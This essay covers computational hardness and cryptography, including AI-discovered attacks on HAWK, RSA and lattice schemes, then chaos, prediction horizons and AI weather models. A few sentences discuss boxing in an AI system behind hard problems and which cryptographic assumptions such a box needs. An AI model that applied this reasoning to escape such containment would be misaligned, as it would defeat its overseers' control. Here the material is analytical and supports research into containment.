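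A real code failed for a similar reason. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one based on a version of the knapsack problem. To read a message, an eavesdropper had to find which numbers on a public list added up to a given total. This is NP-hard for lists in general, but Merkle and Hellman made their lists by disguising easy ones, so that the intended recipient could read the message. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time algorithm for getting past the disguise.

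### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that fit what theorists knew. He illustrated them with a story in which a teacher wants to embarrass the young mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss with a problem that Gauss can't solve but the teacher can show is solvable.

| World | What is hard | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Nothing in NP, because P = NP or something close to it holds | Nothing |
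| Heuristica | Only rare instances | Find a hard problem, but with about as much work as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Typical instances of some problems, but one-way functions don't exist | Set hard problems without knowing the answers |
| Minicrypt | Reversing one-way functions, but public-key codes don't exist | Set a hard problem and know the answer |
| Cryptomania | Breaking public-key codes | Agree on such a problem with another pupil while Gauss listens |

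A *public-key* code lets two strangers set up a secret over a line that others can hear, as a browser and a bank do. Most cryptographers assume that we live in Cryptomania, the world where secure codes of this kind exist, but proving it would also prove P ≠ NP.

Adams's proposal to box in an AI system with hard problems would fail in Heuristica, where NP problems are easy on typical instances. Pessiland has NP problems that are hard on average, which would be enough for a box that nobody ever needs to open. If the builders want to be able to open it themselves, they need Minicrypt, where they can generate hard instances together with their solutions.

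### Why insight can weaken public-key codes

The problems behind today's public-key codes are probably not NP-hard. Factoring, for example, can be put as a yes-or-no problem that asks whether a number has a factor, other than 1, below some limit. The complete list of prime factors is a short proof of either answer. If factoring were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have short proofs for its no answers too, which most theorists think is false. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, calls factoring and the related discrete logarithm problem "tricky edge-case problems" for this reason.

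The main evidence that they are hard is therefore that skilled people have tried to solve them and failed. They lack the reductions that link 3SAT to thousands of other problems. A fast method for factoring would not suggest that P equals NP. Peter Shor found such a method for quantum computers in 1994.

### HAWK and RSA

HAWK was a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review for a possible US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000.

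Anthropic summarises the result as halving HAWK's key strength, though its estimates of the total work fall by somewhat less. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimate for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, or fewer than 300 billion, and the estimates for the two larger versions fell from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182. A machine doing 10^18 steps a second would still need about 10 million years to do 2^108 steps.

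The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the lost security, as A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering (2026) points out. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, which larger keys would reduce. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Anyone who can factor a large number can break RSA, a public-key code. Scientific American reports that Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 digits, on 3 September, apparently without AI. The previous record, RSA-250, took about 2,700 years of processor time in 2020 (Schneier on Security, *RSA-250 Factored*, 2020). Sixteen days after Lu's result, an effort that used Claude factored RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits.

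These records are much less worrying than the attack on HAWK. RSA-896 takes only about seven times as much work to factor as RSA-250, by the usual formula for the number field sieve, the best published method for numbers of this size. A typical RSA key has 2,048 binary digits and would take roughly 30 billion times as much work as RSA-896.

Famous successes don't show how often AI attacks fail. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a test of 191 tasks, drawn mainly from four US standards competitions. Five leading models each broke 65% to 86% of the schemes with known practical breaks. Of the schemes with no known practical break, each model broke 6 to 12 at full strength.

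### Structured lattices

Many codes designed to withstand quantum computers rely on a problem called *learning with errors*. The task is to find the unknowns in a long list of simultaneous equations after a small random error has been added to the right-hand side of each. Elimination, the method taught in school, would find them quickly if there were no errors, but its steps combine the errors until they swamp the answer. This is a case of the closest vector problem, whose many-dimensional grid cryptographers call a *lattice*.

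If all the coefficients are random, a block of *n* equations in *n* unknowns contains n^2 numbers, which makes the keys large. Designers therefore often use structured lattices, which need only *n* numbers per block because each row is a shifted copy of the row above, with some signs changed.

On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the running time as about

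n^(poly(k) × log n),

where *n* is the size of each block, *k* is the number of blocks that make up the secret, and poly(k) is some polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed, the running time is *quasi-polynomial*, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

Larger keys are a poor defence against such an attack. If it takes *n*^(log *n*) steps, with the logarithm to base 2, then *n* = 1,024 gives 2^100 steps, and *n* must grow to about 18,000 to give 2^200. Against an attack like the one on HAWK, doubling *n* would be enough for the same increase.

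The US standards agency NIST bases its two main standards for withstanding quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on structured lattices. But both keep *n* at 256 and increase *k* for more security, and the number of operations the attack needs grows exponentially with a power of *k*. CIRG says that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. By comparison, Lloyd estimated about 2^400 operations for all the matter in the observable universe since the Big Bang. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

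In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the result had lowered Anthropic's own "long-term confidence" in two standards. CIRG expects other researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reach the sizes in use. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices. These attacks need no quantum computer, build on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and take slightly less than exponential time. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking in 2022 why designers didn't accept larger keys in return for a less structured problem, and never getting an answer that fully made sense.

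Anthropic published three other papers at the same time, which CIRG says strengthen the theoretical case for the security of codes that use unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice code. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured codes are secure. However, a failed search, even by a strong attacker, doesn't prove that no better attack exists.

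Lattice codes also have a guarantee that NP-hardness alone can't provide. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that a method for solving typical instances of some lattice problems would solve even the hardest instances of a related one. However, nobody has shown that the related problem is NP-hard, and OpenAI's proof about the closest vector problem applies only to closer approximations than an attacker would need. For structured lattices, the guarantee assumes that problems on structured lattices are hard in the worst case. In June, five months before Anthropic's result, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) warned that no expert would still advocate relying on this for ideal lattices, one type of structured lattice.

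Some attacks fail when people check them. In August, three cryptographers refuted a claim that a quantum method could quickly solve a problem closely linked to lattices. Bernstein (2026) reports their computer-checked proof that the method's cost, allowing for its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9).

### Optiland

In Computational Complexity's *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2021), Lance Fortnow uses the name *Optiland* for a world in which people can solve many of the toughest NP-complete problems in practice and still keep secrets. The name is a play on Pessiland, which has the worst of both, with hard problems and no codes. Optiland concerns the instances people actually meet, so it is not a sixth world on Impagliazzo's list, and we could live in Optiland and Cryptomania at once.

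Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) asks what P = NP would let us do, apart from breaking codes, that we can't already do by other means. If P = NP and the method is fast enough to use, a computer could find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. AI systems now find many such proofs without P = NP, and by November 2026 Fortnow thought we were getting close to Optiland.

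AI has brought many of the benefits of P = NP, but a fast method for NP-complete problems could do more. It could determine whether a random 3SAT formula with 10,000 variables at the threshold is satisfiable, or find the smallest circuit for a small task and prove that it is the smallest. It would also be guaranteed to work every time, whereas AI systems still fail on many open problems.

In June, Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that codes "remain unbreakable", a claim that now looks weaker. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some codes now in use, though without posing "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They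 said that NIST's new standards don't share these weaknesses, which are also unrelated to the lattice papers. They have not published the details. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the government's advice that the weakened codes probably include the common 256-bit elliptic curves, but neither company has confirmed this.

None of this suggests that one-way functions don't exist. AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher, scrambles data in repeated rounds. Anthropic's July report describes a new attack on AES, but only on versions with fewer rounds than people use. If every public-key code were broken but AES remained secure, we would be in Minicrypt, where people who already shared a key could still keep secrets but strangers could no longer agree on one over an open line.

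Still, the two halves of Optiland are in tension. AI systems make practical problems easier largely by finding structure in them, and a public-key code needs hidden structure so that its owner can read the messages. A reasoner that gets better at finding structure will probably get better at breaking such codes too. Anyone building one of Adams's boxes should therefore prefer a secret-key cipher, or at least a public-key code based on unstructured lattices, though either is less convenient.

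## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted?

People predicting a chaotic system are limited by not knowing its exact starting state, rather than by computing power as codebreakers are. How far ahead they can predict depends on how small their initial error is and how fast it grows.

### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

Suppose two copies of a chaotic system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. After a time t, the distance between them is roughly

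δ(t) ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt).

The number λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the limit of (1/t) × ln(δ(t)/δ₀), first as δ₀ shrinks to zero and then as t goes to infinity. The order matters because exponential growth stops once the error is about as large as the system's range of motion, and shrinking δ₀ first keeps the error far below that size. The *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7).

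Now suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the time T at which the forecast fails:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the *prediction horizon*. Beyond it, a forecast of the exact state is no better than a guess from the system's usual statistics.

Better measurement gains little time because of the logarithm in this formula. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1,000), or about 6.9, Lyapunov times, however good the measurement was before. The astronomer Jacques Laskar gives an example in *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012). An error of 15 metres in the Earth's starting position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, after 100 million. For the error to take 200 million years to grow that large,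 astronomers would have to know the starting position to within 1.5 nanometres.

Rounding errors inside a computer grow in the same way. As *How chaotic is chaos?* explains, a simulation of a chaotic system closely follows a path from a starting point slightly different from the one the user entered. But it is easier to double the number of digits in a computation than in a physical measurement. Doubling them makes each step of the simulation at most a few times slower and roughly doubles the time before rounding spoils the result.

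### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger's essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* works this out for a simplified machine. Three round disks stand at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the ball bounces between them without losing speed. Each disk has radius R, and the gap between any two is L. The calculation compares two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart:

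1. A ball aimed a distance b to one side of a disk's centre hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The two balls therefore hit at angles that differ by dθ, where db = R cos θ × dθ.
2. Each ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, so a change of dθ in where it hits changes its new direction by 2dθ.
3. The balls travel at least L before reaching another disk. By then they are at least 2L × dθ apart.
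4. Substituting for dθ gives a new distance of at least 2L × db/(R cos θ). Because cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least (2L/R) × db.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so 12 bounces multiply it by at least 5^12, or about 244 million. An initial error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the centre might miss it.

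If time is counted in bounces instead of seconds, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6. Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about four bounces. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would allow a forecast of three bounces, and making it a million times more accurate, to atomic precision, would add fewer than nine more.

Heninger grants that expert players score highly anyway, by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the board.

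### Why quantum mechanics stops further refinement

Heninger also claims that nobody can determine a pinball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, even in principle. This is too pessimistic, because the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors already register movements far smaller than an atomic nucleus in their 40-kilogram mirrors.

There is a limit to how small the error can be, but it is much lower. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a ball of mass m with position error a must have a sideways velocity error of at least ħ/(2ma), where ħ is about 10^-34 joule-seconds. In the time t before the next collision, that velocity error adds ħt/(2ma) to the position error. This added error grows as a shrinks, and the total is smallest when a = √(ħt/2m). Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculate that the smallest possible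 error for a billiard ball is about 5 × 10^-17 metres, roughly two million times smaller than an atom.

If a pinball has about the same limit, its path can be predicted for 21 bounces instead of 12. Heninger's floor was too high by a factor of two million, but correcting it adds only nine bounces, so the conclusion still holds. On a real billiard table, the balls travel further between collisions relative to their size, and each collision multiplies the error by about 70. Albrecht and Phillips find that after only eight collisions, quantum uncertainty determines which ball is hit next.

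A fully quantum mechanical calculation wouldn't help. It treats the ball as a small wave packet, which spreads at the same rate as the errors above, as AI Impacts explains in an appendix to the pinball essay. After a dozen or two bounces, the packet covers the whole board, and the theory gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

### From pendulums to planets

Lyapunov times vary enormously, so the prediction horizon is not always as short as a few bounces. The figures below for neurons and the Earth's mantle come from AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), those for the billiard and Saturn's moon Hyperion from the lecture slides *Od Gravitonu k Chaosu*, and those for the planets and Pluto from *Surfing on the Edge* (2007).

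| System | Lyapunov time | Gain from measuring 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop double pendulum (one rod hanging from another) | A fraction of a second | A second or two |
| Neurons, when they behave chaotically | Usually under a second | Under 7 seconds |
| Ball in a stadium-shaped billiard | A few seconds | Under a minute |
| Tumbling of Hyperion | 36 days | About 8 months |
| Flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, if chaotic | Probably over 100,000 years | Probably over 690,000 years |
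| Inner planets | About 5 million years | About 35 million years |
| Pluto | About 20 million years | About 140 million years |

These are estimates. For example, *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) gives an average of 4.3 million years for the inner planets.

Chaos matters to a planner only if it makes the system unpredictable before the plan ends. The planets' orbits are chaotic, yet astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. The mantle moves too slowly for chaos to affect any human forecast of it. Systems can also be hard to predict for other reasons. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because nobody can measure what is happening inside a fault and partly because rock breaks quickly once it starts to break.

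Weather is missing from the table because no single Lyapunov time describes it.

### Lorenz's model of 1963

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made chaos famous with a very simple model of a fluid heated from below. *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) traces how Lorenz reduced an earlier and longer description by Barry Saltzman to three variables. With the usual constants, the equations are

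dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is how fast the fluid turns over, and y and z describe temperature differences. The state circles one of two centres an irregular number of times, then switches to the other, and never repeats itself. The system's Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9 per unit of model time, so each extra correct digit in the starting values extends the forecast by about 2.5 units.

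The exponent is only an average. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, shows that from some starting points the error hardly grows for a while, but from others a forecaster soon can't tell which centre the state will be circling. Still, a forecaster with enough correct digits could predict this model as far ahead as they liked.

### The stronger claim of 1969

Six years later Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may not allow even this. In a fluid with motion at many scales, Lorenz wrote, the horizon "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". This is the result that Lorenz presented in 1972 in the talk that asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. (The session's organiser, Philip Merilees, came up with the title. Lorenz had used a sea gull.)

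The reason is that small things change faster than large ones. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days, errors in its clouds double sooner, and errors in the swirls inside the clouds sooner still. Palmer illustrates the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and ignores any detail smaller than a box. Suppose that it can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead, and that its only errors come from the missing detail. Halving the width of the boxes supplies some of that detail. But if errors in the detail still missing grow twice as fast, this gains only three and a half days. The next halving gains half as much again, and so on:

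7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days.

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the original horizon.

The factor of 1/2 is for illustration. In Andrei Kolmogorov's 1941 theory of turbulence, the time a swirl takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so a swirl half as wide turns over in 0.63 of the time. An error takes about one turnover to spread to swirls twice as large. The total time for it to climb from the smallest scales to the largest is then at most

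1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + … ≈ 2.7

turnovers of the largest swirls, however small the error was at the start.

The series adds up to a finite number only if small swirls have enough energy to turn over much faster than large ones. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, explain that they do in Kolmogorov's theory, because energy falls off slowly enough as swirls get smaller. If it fell off much more steeply, every scale would add about the same amount of time and the total would have no limit.

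### Does the limit hold in a real fluid?

In a real fluid the series ends, because viscosity smooths out swirls smaller than about a millimetre. Below that size, errors grow at a single fixed rate and the ordinary formula for T applies again. A forecaster who could make the initial error small enough would therefore be able to predict further ahead.

But extending a forecast even slightly can require impossibly precise measurements. In a wind of 10 metres per second whose largest swirls are a kilometre across, those swirls turn over in less than two minutes. By the estimate of Valadão and colleagues, extending the forecast by one turnover requires roughly 13,700 more correct digits in the starting measurements. The random motion of the molecules would swamp nearly all of those digits.

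In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues tested whether molecular motion alone is enough to ruin a forecast. They ran a simplified model of turbulence many times from exactly the same starting state, changing only the molecular noise. With values typical of air near the ground, their results imply that swirls 10 cm across become unpredictable after about 2 seconds, and swirls a kilometre across after about 17 minutes. Weakening the noise hardly changes these times. Tracking the molecules individually wouldn't help either, because Albrecht and Phillips estimate that in air, the quantum uncertainty in a molecule's position exceeds the molecule's size before even one collision.

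The evidence comes mostly from models like this one, which has a single number for each size of swirl and no layout in space. Full fluid simulations can't yet come close to the turbulence of the atmosphere. Two papers add some support. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) looked for similar moments in a record of real turbulence and measured how they diverged. The errors grew exponentially at first and then more slowly, as theory predicts. *Designing turbulence through hierarchies* (2026) studied a different model, a chain of ever smaller and faster parts, and found that the times errors take to climb the chain form the same kind of series.

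Nobody has proved that the exact equations of fluid flow, the Navier–Stokes equations, have Lorenz's limit. As long as a solution stays smooth, a small enough error at the start stays small for any given time, so the limit can't hold strictly. Whether solutions always stay smooth was an open question until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proved that they don't. It constructs a fluid that starts at rest and reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. This removes one reason to think Lorenz's limit is impossible, but the fluid is driven by a specially designed force, and the proof doesn't establish the limit for anything like weather. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) adds that the result has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids are made of molecules.

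It is doubtful that a butterfly could cause a tornado. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Roger Pielke and two colleagues argue that friction between air molecules would wipe out the effect of its wings before it could grow that large. Valadão and colleagues found that a disturbance this small does shrink at first in their model. It would later grow again, but by then it may be too small to distinguish from molecular noise. This doesn't help forecasters, because the noise is enough to spoil the forecast.

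Tiny errors may also not be the main problem for forecasters today. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied forecasts of two winter storms and concluded that errors in the large-scale starting conditions may often limit such forecasts. These errors are much easier to reduce than tiny ones. Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory shows that forecasts of the atmosphere must eventually fail, but not how soon, so the usual estimate of about two weeks depends on models and the measured accuracy of forecasts.

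### What stays predictable

Past the horizon, a forecaster can often still predict how frequently a system will be in each kind of state. From almost any starting point, Lorenz's three-variable model spends half its time on each side in the long run. The average July rainfall in Paris is easy to estimate, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Bandak and colleagues found that the speeds of the larger swirls followed the same probability distribution whichever kind of noise they used, although any single run was unpredictable.

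Forecasters obtain such distributions by running a model many times from slightly different starting states. Weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts. If 40 of them produce a storm, its probability is roughly 80%. A wide spread among the runs indicates that the atmosphere is in an unpredictable state. Palmer describes how aid agencies, which don't need to know exactly what will happen, now send food and medicine before a disaster when its probability passes a threshold they chose in advance.

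The same method works for the planets. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next five billion years 2,501 times, from starting positions that differed by as little as 0.38 millimetres. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so stretched that the planet could hit Venus or the Sun. No one can predict where the planets will be billions of years from now, but we can be fairly confident that Mercury won't hit either.

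Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics can be unpredictable. A *multistable* system has more than one long-run pattern of behaviour, and its starting state determines which one it follows. With 24.5 in place of the 28 in Lorenz's equations, for example, some starting states lead to endless chaos and others to steady circulation. When starting states with different outcomes lie very close together, a small measurement error makes it impossible to tell which statistics will apply.

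In a *non-stationary* system, the statistics change over time. They can still be predicted if the cause of the change is predictable, as with the seasons. Climate scientists can likewise estimate how a given rise in carbon dioxide will change average temperatures, although they can't foresee every decision that affects emissions. But if the statistics drift chaotically, past records become a poor guide to the future. Markets may be even harder to predict, because traders look for patterns and change them by acting on what they find.

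The sceptics' argument depends heavily on which of these descriptions fits people. Heninger argues in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* that even a nearly perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original's activity within about a second wherever the brain is chaotic. That would rule out predicting exactly how someone's neurons will fire tomorrow, but not predicting that they will go to work, since much of what people do is regular enough for their colleagues to foresee. Chaos would put a low ceiling on predicting behaviour only if the statistics of what people do were unpredictable too. Heninger considers this possible but makes no strong claim, because it is much harder to show that a distribution changes chaotically than to show that a neuron does.

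## Have AI weather models passed the two-week limit?

Weather is the best-measured test of a supposed limit on prediction, because forecasters publish predictions every day and then find out how accurate they were. AI models now forecast most weather variables better than traditional physics-based models do. Two researchers have also used an AI model to reproduce the weather with useful accuracy for almost four weeks, about twice the usual estimate of the limit. But they chose the model's starting state using data on the weather that followed, which isn't available when making a real forecast.

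### Where the two-week figure comes from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 argument that small-scale errors spread to larger scales too fast for better measurement to help. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive large storms, and he later accepted that this made it a poor guide to the actual limit.

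Researchers now usually estimate the limit by running a detailed physics-based model several times from almost identical starting states and measuring how long the runs stay alike. Vonich and Hakim cite results of about 15 to 17 days for the mid-latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, put the limit at 13 days. The estimate depends partly on how much the runs can differ and still count as alike.

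Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth's calculation of a 129-day upper bound on weather prediction. This is how long sunlight takes to replace all the energy in the atmosphere. They used this time because sunlight brings in quantum randomness that gradually destroys information about the starting state. The calculation ignores how errors grow, so it gives no reason to think that forecasts could get anywhere near 129 days.

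### How forecasters score a forecast

The standard score is the *anomaly correlation coefficient* (ACC), which measures how well a forecast predicts departures from normal. At each point on the map, let f be the forecast value minus the average for that place and time of year, and let o be the observed value minus the same average. Then

ACC = sum of (f × o) / √(sum of f² × sum of o²),

where the sums run over the whole map and give each point a weight proportional to its area. The score is 1 if the two patterns match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores size, so a forecast that makes every departure half as large as it should be still scores 1.

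Forecasters usually treat a score of 0.6 as the threshold for a useful forecast. *Smoothness Errors in Dynamics Models and How to Avoid Them* (2026) explains that, according to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the predicted positions of large weather systems have no value below that score. Researchers most often apply this score to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up, because a map of that height shows the major highs and lows. Craig and Selz find that, by a roughly equivalent measure, ECMWF's physics-based forecasts are useful for about seven days.

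### Choosing the starting state with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and then uses its own prediction as the input for the next six. GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. For each start time, they followed these steps:

1. Run GraphCast two days ahead from ERA5's estimate of the weather at the start.
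2. Compare the forecast with what ERA5 shows for those two days.
3. Calculate how each number in the starting state affected the error, and change them all slightly to reduce it. Repeat this up to 100 times.
4. Extend the forecast by three days and repeat, until it covers the whole period.

They did this with 14-day forecasts from 732 start times, two for each day of 2020. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the start times, they used more precise arithmetic and extended the fitting to 32 days. The ACC then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and the forecasts still had some detectable skill at 33 days. The changes to the starting states were no larger than the usual errors in estimating the weather.

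Vonich and Hakim argue that if the two-week limit were real, no starting state could have produced such forecasts. They suggest that errors at small scales may have little effect on large ones. Their strongest evidence is that the forecasts matched the real weather, as recorded in ERA5, not just another run of the same model.

But this result is much less impressive because Vonich and Hakim chose the starting state with hindsight. In the 32-day runs, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and they had used the weather of every one of those days to choose the starting state. Similarly, someone who has watched a pinball bounce 12 times can work out where it started far more precisely than a camera could have measured it, because the bounces magnify small differences, but this doesn't help anyone predict the next game.

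The 14-day runs are a fairer test because the fitting used no weather data from after day 14. From then on, errors grew about as fast as in an ordinary forecast, and the advantage disappeared near day 30. That is about 16 days after the fitting data ended, close to the conventional limit.

It would also be extremely hard to find such a starting state in advance. GraphCast is chaotic too, and a small random error in its starting state eventually doubles about once a day. At that rate, the error would grow by a factor of more than 100 million in 27 days. Ordinary computer arithmetic, with about seven significant digits, was precise enough for only 14 days of fitting.

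### Did the fitting correct the weather or the model?

If the new starting states were closer to the truth, they should also improve other models' forecasts. Vonich and Hakim tried them in Pangu-Weather, an AI model built by Huawei. The improvement peaked on day four, when the squared error was 21% lower on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of the gap has technical causes. For example, GraphCast starts from the weather at two times six hours apart, and Pangu-Weather can use only one of them. But the fitting probably also compensated for GraphCast's own flaws.

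A follow-up supports this explanation. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast separately for each of 36 start dates. Correcting the model with about 90,000 adjustable numbers, equal to 0.25% of the model's total, reduced the ten-day error by 86%, and using only 1,536 reduced it by 71%. Since changing the model works as well as changing the starting state, the improvement alone can't show which was wrong.

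They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The table shows how much the new starting states alone reduced error, on average, over ten days.

| Forecast model | Any change that helped GraphCast | Only changes that helped both models |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather | 14% | 21% |

Most of GraphCast's original gain therefore seems specific to GraphCast. The 21% that carried over to Pangu-Weather is better evidence of a real correction, although the two models could share some errors because both learned from ERA5. Vonich and Hakim say their new results make them less certain that the 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer limit.

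### AI models lack the butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for finding how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig compared six AI models with ICON, a German physics-based model. They ran each model several times from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty.

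In ICON's most detailed runs, with grid points 2.5 kilometres apart, the energy of the differences in wind grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The growth began in areas of heavy rain, where rising air and condensing water magnify small differences, and then spread to larger scales. After about two days, the differences were doubling roughly once a day.

Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora had no fast stage. GraphCast and three other models showed some fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise, such as rounding errors, and was unrelated to rain. In two of these models, it disappeared when Selz and Craig used ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

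This matters for the limit because fast early error growth is why better measurements eventually stop extending the forecast. As Selz and Craig shrank the starting differences, ICON's horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days, while Pangu-Weather's kept growing by the same amount with each tenfold reduction, as if the atmosphere had no limit. They conclude that physics-based models are more reliable on this question.

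The evidence is limited because all these runs started on one date, 26 June 2021, chosen for its strong storms over North America. ICON is also only a model, and nobody can check it by observing two nearly identical atmospheres. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report that four AI models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also struggle to reproduce the fast growth, but their study used the same date.

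The missing effect probably does little harm to everyday forecasts. Today's starting errors are about a thousand times larger than the smallest ones in this test, and errors as large as today's grow in much the same way in AI and physics-based models. In 2022 Selz and colleagues estimated that the fast growth of tiny errors would become the main obstacle only when starting errors fell to about 10% of their present size.

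### Why leaving out detail improves the forecast

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that coarse-grained training data cause both the AI models' accuracy and their missing butterfly effect. Coarse-grained data leave out small, fast motions and some variables. The ERA5 training data come from a model with grid points about 31 kilometres apart, much too far apart to show individual clouds, and most AI models learn to predict 6 to 24 hours ahead in one step.

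To test this, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a simple system devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables representing large-scale weather and 256 fast ones representing small-scale motion. They trained 12 networks with the same design on different versions of the data. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step showed rapid error growth like the butterfly effect. But their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables, at time steps ten times as long. In the networks trained on this coarser data, errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

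A network can learn the average effect of the fast variables without calculating each one, so it leaves out the route by which small errors would spread to the slow variables. A physics-based model with a finer grid gains accuracy by calculating more of the small motions, but it also calculates the rapid growth of errors in them.

They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network's forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days, but the one-hour network's for only 2.0. The one-hour network also shows something like the butterfly effect. This is weaker evidence than the simple system provides, because the one-hour network makes 24 predictions for every one the 24-hour network makes, and each can add error. It also produces more fine detail than ERA5 contains, which suggests some of the rapid growth is not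 physical.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict past weather. Given today's weather, a network learned to estimate yesterday's, then the day before's, and so on. Its estimates remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a matching forecast model.

Running the full equations of the atmosphere backward should be practically impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences over time, much as stirring spreads milk through coffee. Running the equations backward magnifies those differences, so even a tiny error soon overwhelms the calculation. The AI model avoids this problem because its training data contain little of the fine detail in which errors would grow fastest.

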